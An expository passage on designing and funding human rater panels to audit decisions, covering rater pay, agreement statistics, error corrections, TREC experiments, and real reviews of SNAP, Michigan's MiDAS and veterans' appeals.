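HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Inbreeding" in artificial intelligence) relays New Scientist interviews with two AI trainers who used AI in their work. Alice, a pseudonym, felt no guilt about using ChatGPT and said that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts. Carol began using AI to check her work for errors because she was terrified of losing her income. Both accounts suggest that insecure work makes the practice more likely.

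Raters' pay varies widely, even for the same work. Workers interviewed by Bansal said starting pay at GlobalLogic was $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters", who have more specialised knowledge. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises a WIRED investigation which found that super raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

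Advertised rates can mislead too. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, in circe, describes a friend of the writer who wrote mathematics problems for AI training at $50 an hour. Half his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. If both kinds took equal time, he averaged $37.50 an hour, and less after counting two hours of unpaid onboarding and the problems he wasn't paid for because the model solved them too quickly.

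GlobalLogic and its subcontractors laid off more than 200 of Google's AI raters in August 2025, without warning. Many workers linked the layoffs to their complaints about pay and job security, and at least two filed retaliation complaints with the US National Labor Relations Board. One, Andrew Lauzon, said the only reason he received was a "ramp-down on the project". Some workers feared that they had been training an AI system to replace them. Google spokesperson Courtenay Mencini said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, are responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic had not commented when Goreja's article appeared.

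Ten people who agree to talk to a reporter are not a random sample, and some raters are content. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who reviews AI-generated videos says the job gave him the financial stability to keep freelancing. But raters at different employers complain about low pay, time pressure and unpaid training, and *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and TechEquity, has sections on all three.

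Auditors have practical reasons, beyond fairness, to treat raters well. When a rater leaves, the audit loses her training, and her replacement may be harsher or more lenient. A rater who fears for her job is also unlikely to tell a supervisor that the standard makes no sense. The hypothetical city should pay for training time, guarantee work for the whole audit, and warn raters that some files are distressing.

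### What the audit costs

Suppose the invented city has five raters judge each of its 1,200 sampled decisions, and each judgment takes 20 minutes. That adds up to 1,200 × 5 × 20 = 120,000 minutes, or 2,000 hours, which costs $60,000 at $30 an hour.

The city also has to decide how many different people will share the work. If each new rater needs 16 hours of paid training, a larger panel costs more but gives a more precise result. These margins use the same variances as the earlier example:

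| Raters | Decisions each | Training | Rating plus training | 95% margin for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | $14,400 | $74,400 | 4.2 points |
| 60 | 100 | $28,800 | $88,800 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 60 | $48,000 | $108,000 | 3.0 points |

Sixty raters seems reasonable, since the last 40 would cost another $19,200 and narrow the margin by less than half a point. The full budget might then look like this:

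| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2,000 hours at $30 | $60,000 |
| Training | 60 raters × 16 hours at $30 | $28,800 |
| Gold and anchor items | 60 raters × 30 files × 20 minutes at $30 | $18,000 |
| Supervision | 400 hours at $50 | $20,000 |
| Disputed cases | 120 expert hours at $100 | $12,000 |
| Secure access to files | Locked-down computers, removal of names | $15,000 |
| Total | | $153,800 |

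The total is more than two and a half times the cost of the ratings alone. The hours and rates are invented, but any real audit will have these items. A city that budgets only for rating will probably cut the training and the checks. Spread over the 40,000 applications the invented city decides each year, the audit costs just under $4 per application.

The city could easily save money by starting with three raters per decision and adding two more only when the first three disagree on whether the decision fails. If the first three agree, two more can't change the majority verdict. If they split on a third of the decisions, the city needs 4,400 ratings instead of 6,000 and saves $16,000. AI raters might reduce the cost further if they prove good enough for some of the questions.

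### Who employs the panel

Whoever pays for an audit can influence it without changing any ratings. In the invented city, the housing department could hire its own former caseworkers as raters, cut the time per file until nobody reads the attachments, or decline to rehire an auditor who found too many failures. The company that sold the city its software would have even more reason to do these things. A tenants' group that paid for the panel might bias it toward finding failures.

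Whoever pays the raters usually also controls the rating standard. In April 2025, according to Bansal, GlobalLogic gave its raters new guidelines under which a model could repeat hate speech or harassment without committing a safety violation, as long as the user had written it first. Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed. Such a rule may be reasonable, since a model has to repeat a slur to explain or translate it. But if raters switch to it halfway through the year, the number of recorded violations will fall even if the model's behavior does not change.

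Google mainly uses its panels to improve its own products, so it has some reason to want honest scores. A housing department has less reason to want them when its own rules are under review. The invented city should therefore put someone outside the department, such as a city auditor who reports to the council, in charge of the panel's budget and hiring. The department would supply the files and could correct factual errors in the report, but would have no say over the raters, the standard or the publication date.

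The council isn't neutral either, because it wrote the ordinance and may have approved the income rule. It can limit its influence over the auditor by funding several audits in advance and setting a fee that doesn't depend on her findings. Her contract should also run past the next election, so that the councillors whose rule she is judging don't decide whether she keeps her job.

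## Measuring agreement and combining the ratings

The auditor has several ratings for each decision, and they often differ. She needs to know how far the raters agree, and why they sometimes don't, before she can turn the ratings into a failure rate.

### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters in the invented city judge the same 1,000 decisions. Each flags 60 of them as failures, and 30 of those are the same decisions:

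| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A passes | 30 | 910 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Raters A and B agree on 940 of the 1,000 decisions, or 94 percent, but B flags only half of the decisions that A flags.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that the two would reach by luck. If each flagged 6 percent of the decisions at random, both would flag 0.06 × 0.06 of them and both would pass 0.94 × 0.94, so they would agree on 88.72 percent. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they actually covered:

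(0.94 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0528 / 0.1128 ≈ 0.47

Kappa is only 0.47 despite 94 percent agreement because failures are rare, and two people who pass nearly everything will agree on most decisions by chance. If each had flagged 500 decisions and they had still disagreed on 60, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa 0.88. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports a more extreme case from real data, comparing the stage at which AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed in 7,763 cases. The stages matched in 95.1 percent of cases, but over 96 percent of the failures of each company's models came at the first stage. Chance alone would have produced 93.0 percent agreement, so kappa was only 0.29.

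Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected if the raters' pooled answers were shuffled among the items. In the invented city that is 1 − 0.06 / 0.113, or about 0.47 again. Alpha suits a real panel better than Cohen's kappa because it works with any number of raters, with items that only some of them judged, and with scales on which confusing a 1 with a 5 is worse than confusing a 4 with a 5.

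*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether kappa is too low when one answer is very common. Kilem Gwet objects that the chance calculation treats all the ratings as if raters had assigned them at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is always hard to achieve when the items barely differ. Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses a different baseline for chance agreement and gives 0.93 for the invented city's two raters. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is measured.

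For an audit, Kraemer's side seems stronger. The panel's job is to find failures, and these two raters mostly agree about decisions that neither had reason to question. The auditor can avoid much of the dispute by publishing the four counts in the table, from which anyone can calculate any of the measures. She should be wary of verbal labels, because a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" on a widely used scale from 1977, while a textbook page from Stanford NLP uses the same word for 0.67 to 0.8.

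### Why raters disagree

A careless rater might, for example, miss a dismissal letter on page nine of a file. She will often give a different answer when she sees the same file again, and she usually changes her answer once someone points out the letter. Such raters need more time, retraining or replacement, and gold items help identify them.

When a standard is unclear, disagreements between otherwise reliable raters cluster on certain files. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), pairs of search researchers judged results for the same queries and described what they thought the searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one pictured a patient's sibling who was worried about the future. The other pictured someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, and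 rejected almost every page. Both readings were sensible, but kappa for that query was 0.06.

Raters can disagree because their values differ, even when they have read the file carefully and the standard is clear. Suppose a tenant in the invented city gave up his job to care for his dying mother. One rater says he chose to lose his income, and another says no decent person would call it a choice, though they agree on every fact in the file. The council could write a definition that settles how to score the case, but it should know beforehand that it would be taking a side.

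To find out why raters disagree, the auditor can take a random sample of disagreements and ask each rater to reread the file and explain her answer. Some raters will correct a mistake, some will explain that they read a word differently, and some will defend their original judgement. If the raters in this last group split by background, such as caseworkers against former applicants, different values are a likely cause, though differences in knowledge could produce the same pattern.

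There is no reliable general estimate of how common each cause is. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) said the shares were unknown for search. It cited a re-analysis of legal searches that attributed most errors to plain failure to follow the instructions. But the re-analysis covered only judgements that participants had chosen to appeal because they thought them clearly wrong. The paper also cited a study in which more detailed instructions did not reduce errors, so rewriting the standard won't always help.

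### Majority answers and the spread of views

The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet made the classic argument for majority answers in 1785. If each person is right more often than wrong and they err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its advantage grows with the size of the panel. Majority answers are also practical because they give the city a yes or no, and it must either reopen a tenant's case or leave it closed.

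Guerdan and colleagues, whose work on forced answers was discussed earlier, are among those who want evaluations to keep the range of reasonable answers. The simulations by Korn, Welty and their colleagues also support this. A majority vote records a 3–2 split and a unanimous verdict identically. If raters split 3–2 towards failure on each of 100 refusals in the invented city, the majority method reports 100 failures, although 40 percent of the ratings were passes.

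The majority method can also override one group's judgment. If three caseworkers and two former applicants judge every file, and the two groups disagree about a certain kind of refusal, the caseworkers outvote the former applicants every time. A larger panel in the same proportions would make that outcome more certain.

Which method is better depends on what the raters disagree about. A majority vote is a sensible way to find the date of a job loss, which has a right answer, but more votes can't reveal whether leaving work to care for a parent counts as losing an income suddenly. The invented city could use majorities to decide which files to reopen, and publish how many failures were unanimous, how many were 4–1 and how many were 3–2. If most were 3–2, the council would know that its failure rate depends on who happened to be on the panel.

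### Correcting for harsh and cautious raters

Some differences between raters follow a pattern that a statistical model can estimate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe two of these patterns, which are called rater effects. Severity is a tendency to give lower scores than other raters regardless of the quality of the output, and its opposite is leniency. Centrality is a tendency to score in the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad outputs look more alike than they are.

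They correct for both with an item response model, a type of model that exam boards use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Their version, the many-facet Rasch model, adds the rater:

log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = quality of the output − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − that rater's threshold for score k

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A severe rater makes every higher score less likely. The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale, and they are unusually far apart for a rater who avoids the ends. The computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings together, then reports each output's quality, adjusted for the raters' severity and use of the scale.

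A simple version is enough for the invented city's yes-or-no answers. Suppose a harsh rater's log-odds of failing a file are 0.7 higher than an average rater's. If the average rater has a 50 percent chance of failing a file, she has about a 67 percent chance. A 20 percent chance becomes about 33 percent, and a 1 percent chance becomes about 2 percent. Her harshness changes the probability most on borderline files, so subtracting a fixed number of points from her failure rate would be a poor correction.

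Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the full model on data from OpenAI, in which 15 trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI models. Three raters tended to be severe and three lenient, and one of the severe raters, number 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. By raw averages, the T5 model led the AI systems and the best model trained on human feedback came third. After correction for the raters' tendencies, two models trained on human feedback ranked above every other source, including the human writers. Severe raters, including number 10, had scored the model that now ranked first.

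The result shows that the choice of raters can change a ranking, but it doesn't prove that the corrected ranking is right, because nothing outside the ratings was available to check it against. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their work a proof of concept, also fitted the model to each source separately after a version covering all the sources failed. Scores from separate fits may not share the same zero.

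The model requires raters whose work overlaps, which is another reason to assign files at random. The correction measures each rater's severity against the rest of the panel, so it can identify a harsh rater among lenient colleagues but can't show which of them applies the standard correctly.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The Dawid-Skene method estimates how often each rater is right when nobody knows the correct answers. Two statisticians, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, published it in 1979. It works by going back and forth between the raters and the items:

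1. Take the majority answer on each file as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater's answers with that guess to estimate what share of failures she catches and what share of sound decisions she clears. Estimate the overall failure rate too.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each file is a failure, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, with the new probabilities as the guess, until the numbers stop changing.

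The third step can overturn a majority. Suppose the current estimate of the failure rate for refusals is 20 percent. Rater A catches 90 percent of failures and clears 95 percent of sound decisions, while B and C each catch 60 percent and clear 80 percent. A passes a file that B and C fail. The joint probability that the refusal is a failure, A missed it and the others caught it is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.0072. The joint probability that it is sound, A cleared it and the others were both wrong is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.0304. Given these ratings, the probability of failure is 0.0072 / (0.0072 + 0.0304), or 19 percent, so the combined rating is a pass, the same as A's.

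This improves on counting votes if raters differ in skill and their mistakes are independent. If most of them share a mistake, the method will score the few who avoid it as inaccurate and give them less weight. It treats a rater whose values differ from the majority's the same way. A rater's accuracy is also hard to estimate when failures are rare. In the invented city's budget with 60 raters, each judges about 100 decisions, of which perhaps a dozen are failures. If a rater caught 80 percent of those failures, the margin of error on that figure would be more than 20 points. Gold items add some firmer evidence of accuracy.

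### How rating errors distort a failure rate

When failures are rare, raters' mistakes inflate the measured failure rate, but an auditor can correct for them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are failures, a true rate of 5 percent. Raters correctly flag 80 percent of the failures, or 40 decisions, and wrongly flag 10 percent of the sound decisions, or 95. The reported rate is then 13.5 percent, and most of the 135 flags are mistakes.

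If the auditor knows the two error rates, she can work backwards. Call the true rate t. The reported rate is made up of the failures that raters catch and the sound decisions that they wrongly flag:

0.135 = 0.80 × t + 0.10 × (1 − t) = 0.10 + 0.70 × t

So t = (0.135 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.05, or 5 percent. In general:

true rate = (reported rate + share of sound decisions cleared − 1) / (share of failures caught + share of sound decisions cleared − 1)

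Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for ratings by AI models. Its effect is largest where reported rates are low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same criticism. The model identified 87.1 percent of the matching pairs and correctly rejected 96.8 percent of the others. With those figures, the correction lowers a reported rate of 6 percent to 3.3 percent but barely changes a reported rate of 20 percent.

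The correction depends on knowing the error rates precisely, especially the share of sound decisions that raters clear. If that share is 92 percent instead of 90, a reported failure rate of 13.5 percent corresponds to a true rate of 7.6 percent. If it is 88 percent, the true rate is 2.2 percent. An error of ten points in either direction in the share of failures caught matters less, giving a true rate of 4.4 or 5.8 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found the same for rare violations on an online platform, where wrongly flagged items are the main source of error.

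*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the corrected rate turns negative if the reported rate is lower than the rate of wrong flags. If raters in the example reported only 8 percent, the formula would give about −3 percent, and the error rates or the sample would need rechecking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which happens when raters do little better than guess.

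The error rates used for the correction should come from decisions that resemble the audit's own, so the auditor should have experts recheck a random part of the sample without seeing the panel's answers. The auditor already has error rates from the gold items, but using those would make the correction remove too much, because a good set of gold items includes plenty of hard cases, and raters make more mistakes on those than on ordinary files.

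With a random recheck, she can also use a simpler correction. Suppose the invented city's panel fails 13.5 percent of all 1,200 sampled decisions. Experts recheck 200 of these at random. The panel had failed 28 of the 200 (14 percent), but the experts fail only 11 (5.5 percent). The panel's rate was 8.5 points too high on these files, so the estimate for the whole sample is 13.5 − 8.5, or 5 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines a refined form of this method, which adjusts how much weight the panel's ratings get. Either way, mistakes by the experts can make the estimate wrong.

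The published margin has to include the uncertainty from the recheck. In this example, rechecking 200 files leaves a margin of more than 4 points either way, nearly as large as the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that covers both sources of error. The wider margin can change a study's conclusion. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected an automatic scorer, the difference between two conditions shrank from 11.3 points to 3.2, and the confidence interval included zero.

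Combining several ratings of each decision reduces the rating errors themselves. If five raters with the same error rates judge each decision independently, a majority catches 94.2 percent of failures and wrongly flags only 0.86 percent of sound decisions. With a true failure rate of 5 percent, the reported rate is then 0.05 × 0.942 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.5 percent. An auditor who corrects this figure must use the majority's error rates, because a single rater's would push the result below zero.

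### Why a larger panel keeps shared mistakes

The 5.5 percent figure assumes that the raters make their errors independently. Suppose all five misjudge the same files, perhaps because one big landlord's standard letter looks like an eviction notice but isn't one. Each rater still catches 80 percent of failures and clears 90 percent of sound decisions, but they always vote together, so their kappa is 1. The majority would then report 13.5 percent, and enlarging the panel to 500 raters who make the same errors wouldn't change that.

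Most panels fall somewhere in between. Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors on the same file, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n times that of a single error. The n raters are therefore worth only this many independent ones:

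n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Raters per decision | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

At r = 0.3, a hundred raters are worth about 3.3 independent raters, and no panel can be worth more than 1 / 0.3, or about 3.33. Money is much better spent on reducing the correlation than on adding raters. Ten raters at r = 0.1 are worth about 5.3 independent ones, which is more than a hundred raters are worth at r = 0.3.

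Raters' errors tend to be correlated when they come from the same profession, learned from the same flawed example, or read files missing the same document. To reduce this correlation, the auditor can hire people with different backgrounds and have a second trainer teach half the panel. She can't measure r from the ratings alone, because agreement on a wrong answer looks like agreement on a right one. The experts' recheck also helps her tell the two apart. If the panel's mistakes are mostly unanimous, adding raters won't fix them, and the auditor should look for what those files have in common.

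### What the TREC experiments showed

Search researchers have known for decades that their judges disagree, but they still trust their evaluations, largely because of experiments by Ellen Voorhees, a computer scientist at NIST. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), she tested whether the choice of judge changed the results.

She used 48 topics from the fourth TREC. The person who wrote each topic had already judged which documents were relevant, and two more assessors rejudged up to 200 of the relevant documents and 200 of the others. The topic's writer and a second assessor both called relevant only 42 to 49 percent of the documents that either called relevant. For comparison, the invented city's two raters both flagged a third of the decisions that either flagged. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* later estimated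 that the TREC overlap would have been 30 to 35 percent if assessors had rejudged every document.

Voorhees then ranked the competing search systems many times, using a different combination of assessors' judgements each time. She compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide from her work, gives the average as 0.938, which means about 3 percent of pairs of systems changed places. Results were similar with other topics, measures and kinds of assessors, and with group judgements in place of one person's.

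Later repeats mostly gave similar results. Parry and colleagues had two new annotators judge each of 43 topics from 2019, using four grades of relevance instead of two. Agreement was even lower, but the average tau was 0.897. However, some systems based on large language models lost several places under the new judgements. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) rejudged 28 topics in an evaluation of cross-language search. By its main measure, tau was 0.829 for Chinese documents and 0.650 for another language, though the figures are unsteady because there were so few topics.

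Like the harsh raters discussed earlier, a strict assessor lowers every system's score by roughly the same amount, so the scores change but the ranking doesn't. As Voorhees writes in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, "absolute score changes when assessor changes". In the 2012 reanalysis of Voorhees's data, the original assessors would have judged 8.2 percent of the documents relevant, and the two sets of replacements 9.0 and 12.6 percent. Upadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern with an AI rater. It ranked search systems much as NIST's assessors did, but for an average question with 332 passages, the assessors marked 172 as unrelated to the query and the AI rater only 108.

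An audit's failure rate is an absolute score, so it depends on how strict the panel is. Suppose a strict panel in the invented city fails 24 percent of refusals under the twelve-month income average and 14 percent under a three-month average, while a lenient panel fails 14 and 8 percent. Both panels favour the three-month rule, so the council could reasonably rely on either to choose between the two rules. But the council has resolved to suspend the twelve-month rule if more than 15 percent of refusals fail, and only the strict panel's ratings would trigger that. The panels' agreement on the ranking doesn't show which panel is right, so the city also needs the experts' recheck and the tenants' eviction records.

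## What existing human reviews of official and automated decisions have found

Governments and online platforms already have people re-judge samples of decisions, sometimes tens of thousands a year. Nearly all of these reviews check whether decisions followed the rules. They still show the problems an auditor of decisions about people faces, including agencies that gain or lose money depending on the score.

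### Food assistance in the United States

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps people with low incomes buy food. The states run it, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees them. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP, and its reviewers check again whether each household qualifies and how much it should receive. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, the states review about 50,000 cases a year. The reviewers interview the household and check its circumstances against other sources, so they can find mistakes that the original file doesn't show.

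Federal staff then review about half of these cases again. USDA uses both sets of findings to estimate each state's payment error rate, much as an auditor can use experts' rechecks to correct a panel's failure rate. The national rate is the average of the state rates, weighted by the benefits each state pays.

USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion, which adds overpayments and underpayments together. If one household entitled to $300 gets $400 and another entitled to $300 gets $200, the state has spent the right total, but its error is $200 out of $600, or 33 percent. Most errors are unintentional, as when a client forgets to report a change in income or an agency miscalculates a household's expenses, so the rate does not measure fraud. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, calls the rate "often misunderstood"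 for this reason.

SNAP quality control checks whether cases follow the program's rules. The federal regulations, published in the eCFR, list four objectives: to measure whether the caseload is valid, determine error rates, guide corrective action and establish what states owe for excessive errors. None of these concerns whether people have enough to eat. A household can receive exactly the amount the rules allow and still run out of food before the month ends. An overpayment counts toward the error rate even if the household spent it on groceries.

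The payment error rate also leaves out everyone who gets nothing, because the states sample only households that receive benefits. eCFR's *Performance Reporting System* (2021) provides for a separate review of "negative" cases, such as refusals, but that review doesn't cover eligible people who never applied. A state could lower its error rate by demanding more payslips and bank statements, which would probably help it calculate benefits more accurately. But some eligible families would give up on the paperwork and go without benefits.

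For years, USDA paid bonuses to the states with the lowest and most improved error rates, and it could fine states whose rates stayed high. The Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2013 several states manipulated their reviews on the advice of a consultant, Julie Osnes. According to USDA's inspector general (USDA OIG, 2021), Wisconsin gave error cases extra scrutiny in the hope of overturning the error or dropping the case, and left verifying information out of documents it made available to USDA. Wisconsin collected bonuses for 2009, 2010 and 2011 that it had not earned.

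Rechecking only the cases that reviewers mark as errors lowers the reported error rate, even if the recheck is honest. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 cases, of which 100 contain errors. They miss 20 of the errors and wrongly mark 20 sound cases, so they report 100 errors, or 10 percent, which happens to be right. If the state rechecks only the 100 marked cases, it will correctly remove 20 of them and report 8 percent. To keep the rate accurate, it would also have to recheck the other 900, which include the 20 missed errors. The same applies to any panel whose results an agency can challenge. If a housing department may dispute the failures, someone should also recheck a random share of the passes.

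Leaving out documents undermined the federal review, which was supposed to catch such problems. A second reviewer who relies on the first for evidence provides little independent check.

The states settled without trials, so no court tested the allegations in detail. Florida agreed to pay $17.5 million, according to the Justice Department. The Northside Sun reported that Mississippi, which had paid the consultant $463,000, later had to pay the federal government about $5 million, and that six other states had paid back a total of $41 million. Other states had problems too. USDA stopped publishing error rates for 2015 and 2016 while it examined every state's reviews, and USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2018) reported data problems that needed correcting in 42 states. The new national rate, 6.3 percent for 2017, was higher than the last one published. USDA described it as more accurate, so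 nobody could tell how much of the rise came from worse decisions and how much from better measurement.

Under a law that President Trump signed in July 2025, states with an error rate of 6 percent or more will have to cover 5, 10 or 15 percent of their SNAP benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027. For the first year, states can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates, Grocery Dive reports. If a state pays out $1 billion in benefits, an increase in its error rate from 5.9 to 6 percent would raise the amount it owes from nothing to $50 million.

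A handful of sampled cases could make that difference. States review fewer than 1,000 cases each on average. With a sample of that size, a 6 percent share of wrong decisions would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The margin for a rate measured in dollars is probably wider because errors vary so much in size. APHSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026) calls the rates "complex, sensitive measures that can fluctuate significantly". APHSA represents the state agencies that would have to pay, but the arithmetic supports its claim. A charge that rose gradually from zero would give states less reason to dispute individual cases.

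### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The state auditor general's report that April also found that the unemployment agency needed to give people a better explanation of why it was accusing them.

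Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state had some of these cases reviewed and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings in them were wrong.

According to the Associated Press (2017), that figure covers only the fraud findings from those years that the computer system made. The state also reviewed about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. In May, Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the state had confirmed about 52.5 percent of the cases reviewed so far that year and reversed 47.5 percent. The most likely reason for the lower reversal rate is that employees had played some part in more of these cases. If so, their involvement made the findings much more accurate, but almost half were still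 wrong.

Michigan's unemployment agency finished its review of fraud determination cases in August 2017 and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

This was a rule check, since the reviewers were deciding whether each case met the legal standard for fraud. It was also one-sided, because they re-judged only people whom the state had accused. The results therefore don't measure how much real fraud MiDAS missed. An agency that responded by raising its threshold for accusations could not tell from these results whether the new threshold was too high.

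A much smaller review could have revealed the problem years earlier. If 93 percent of the automated findings were wrong from the start, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly have included at least 15 wrong ones. One experienced caseworker could have read 20 files in a few days. The agency did not announce until autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings, which had by then been used to accuse people for about two years.

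### Veterans' benefit appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans who were refused disability compensation or other benefits. For almost 15 years, it picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. The program was meant to measure the Board's accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that a court later overturned or sent back.

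*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) tested whether having attorneys review draft decisions in veterans' cases changed the outcomes. The drafts for review were chosen at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike in every other way. Ho's team compared the two groups in nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won. With a sample that large, a useful effect would have been hard to miss.

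The Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. But *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that when veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them.

The two figures differ partly because appealed decisions are not a fair sample, so three quarters is not the error rate for all decisions. The court often sends a case back because the Board explained its reasoning badly, and the veteran may lose again once the Board explains it better. The reviewers also counted errors very leniently. If 40 of 100 drafts had reasoning that the court would reject, but reviewers objected to only six, the Board would report 94 percent accuracy.

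The same leniency helps explain why the program had no effect. If 91 to 95 percent of the drafts passed, at most 9 percent got a correction memo, and the rest went out as they would have without a review. Ho and his co-authors conclude that the program was probably ineffective by design, because finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy figure. One of them, David Ames, had run the review office. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, says the Board used the program to placate Congress "with the appearance of accuracy".

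A serious argument for lenient review is that strict reviewers can replace a judge's view with their own when reasonable people might differ, as Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) point out in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*. The Board's mistake was to publish the result as "accuracy", which most readers would take to mean that the decisions were right. It could fairly have described the decisions as "free of obvious legal errors".

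The problem continued after the study. By November 2023, the Board was sampling about 300 drafts a month, which by its own calculation gave a yearly margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. But *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that reviewers still counted only errors they considered "undebatable". They told a judge about an error only if most of the team and its chief agreed, and the judge could ignore it. The Board did not track whether judges made the corrections. GAO examined four years of accuracy rates but could not verify two of them because the Board had lost data. Over the previous three fiscal years, the court had sent back about 80 percent of the decisions that veterans appealed.

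GAO also recommended that the Board study whether its judges decide similar cases alike. The Board disagreed but generally accepted the other three recommendations.

This was also a rule check, since the reviewers looked for legal mistakes and did not ask whether injured veterans were getting the support that Congress intended. The study's design is still worth copying in a purpose check. The invented city could send its panel's findings to caseworkers on a random half of the files to find out whether the feedback prevents evictions.

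### Food inspectors who checked each other

Ho got a better result from a much simpler review. In King County, Washington, he and the county's food-safety program randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review. As Ho describes it, each of these inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. The pair took turns leading inspections of restaurants and other food businesses, and each scored the health-code violations independently before comparing notes.

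Pairs of inspectors visiting the same kitchen together disagreed 60 percent of the time. The county used the disagreements in weekly sessions to identify the hardest parts of the code and write clearer guidance on them. The researchers then examined more than 28,000 inspections that staff had carried out alone. Inspectors in the peer-review group found and scored 17 to 19 percent more violations than the others, and their results varied less from one inspector to the next. The county made peer review standard practice.

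More violations don't necessarily mean better inspections, since inspectors may become fussier when they know a colleague is watching. But Stanford Lawyer reports that the increase came mostly from inspectors who had rarely cited anything before, which brought them closer to their colleagues. One would expect this if they had been overlooking violations. Still, the trial was another rule check, with no independent record of which violations were real, and consistency among inspectors does not show that fewer people got food poisoning.

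The veterans' program and the inspectors' program both had experienced staff look for errors in a random sample of work. But the inspectors saw the evidence firsthand, scored it before they knew each other's answers, and had no published accuracy rate to protect. The trial can't show which of these differences mattered most. An agency can easily copy the last one by using one set of reviews for feedback and having someone else produce the published score.

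### Posts and videos that break the rules

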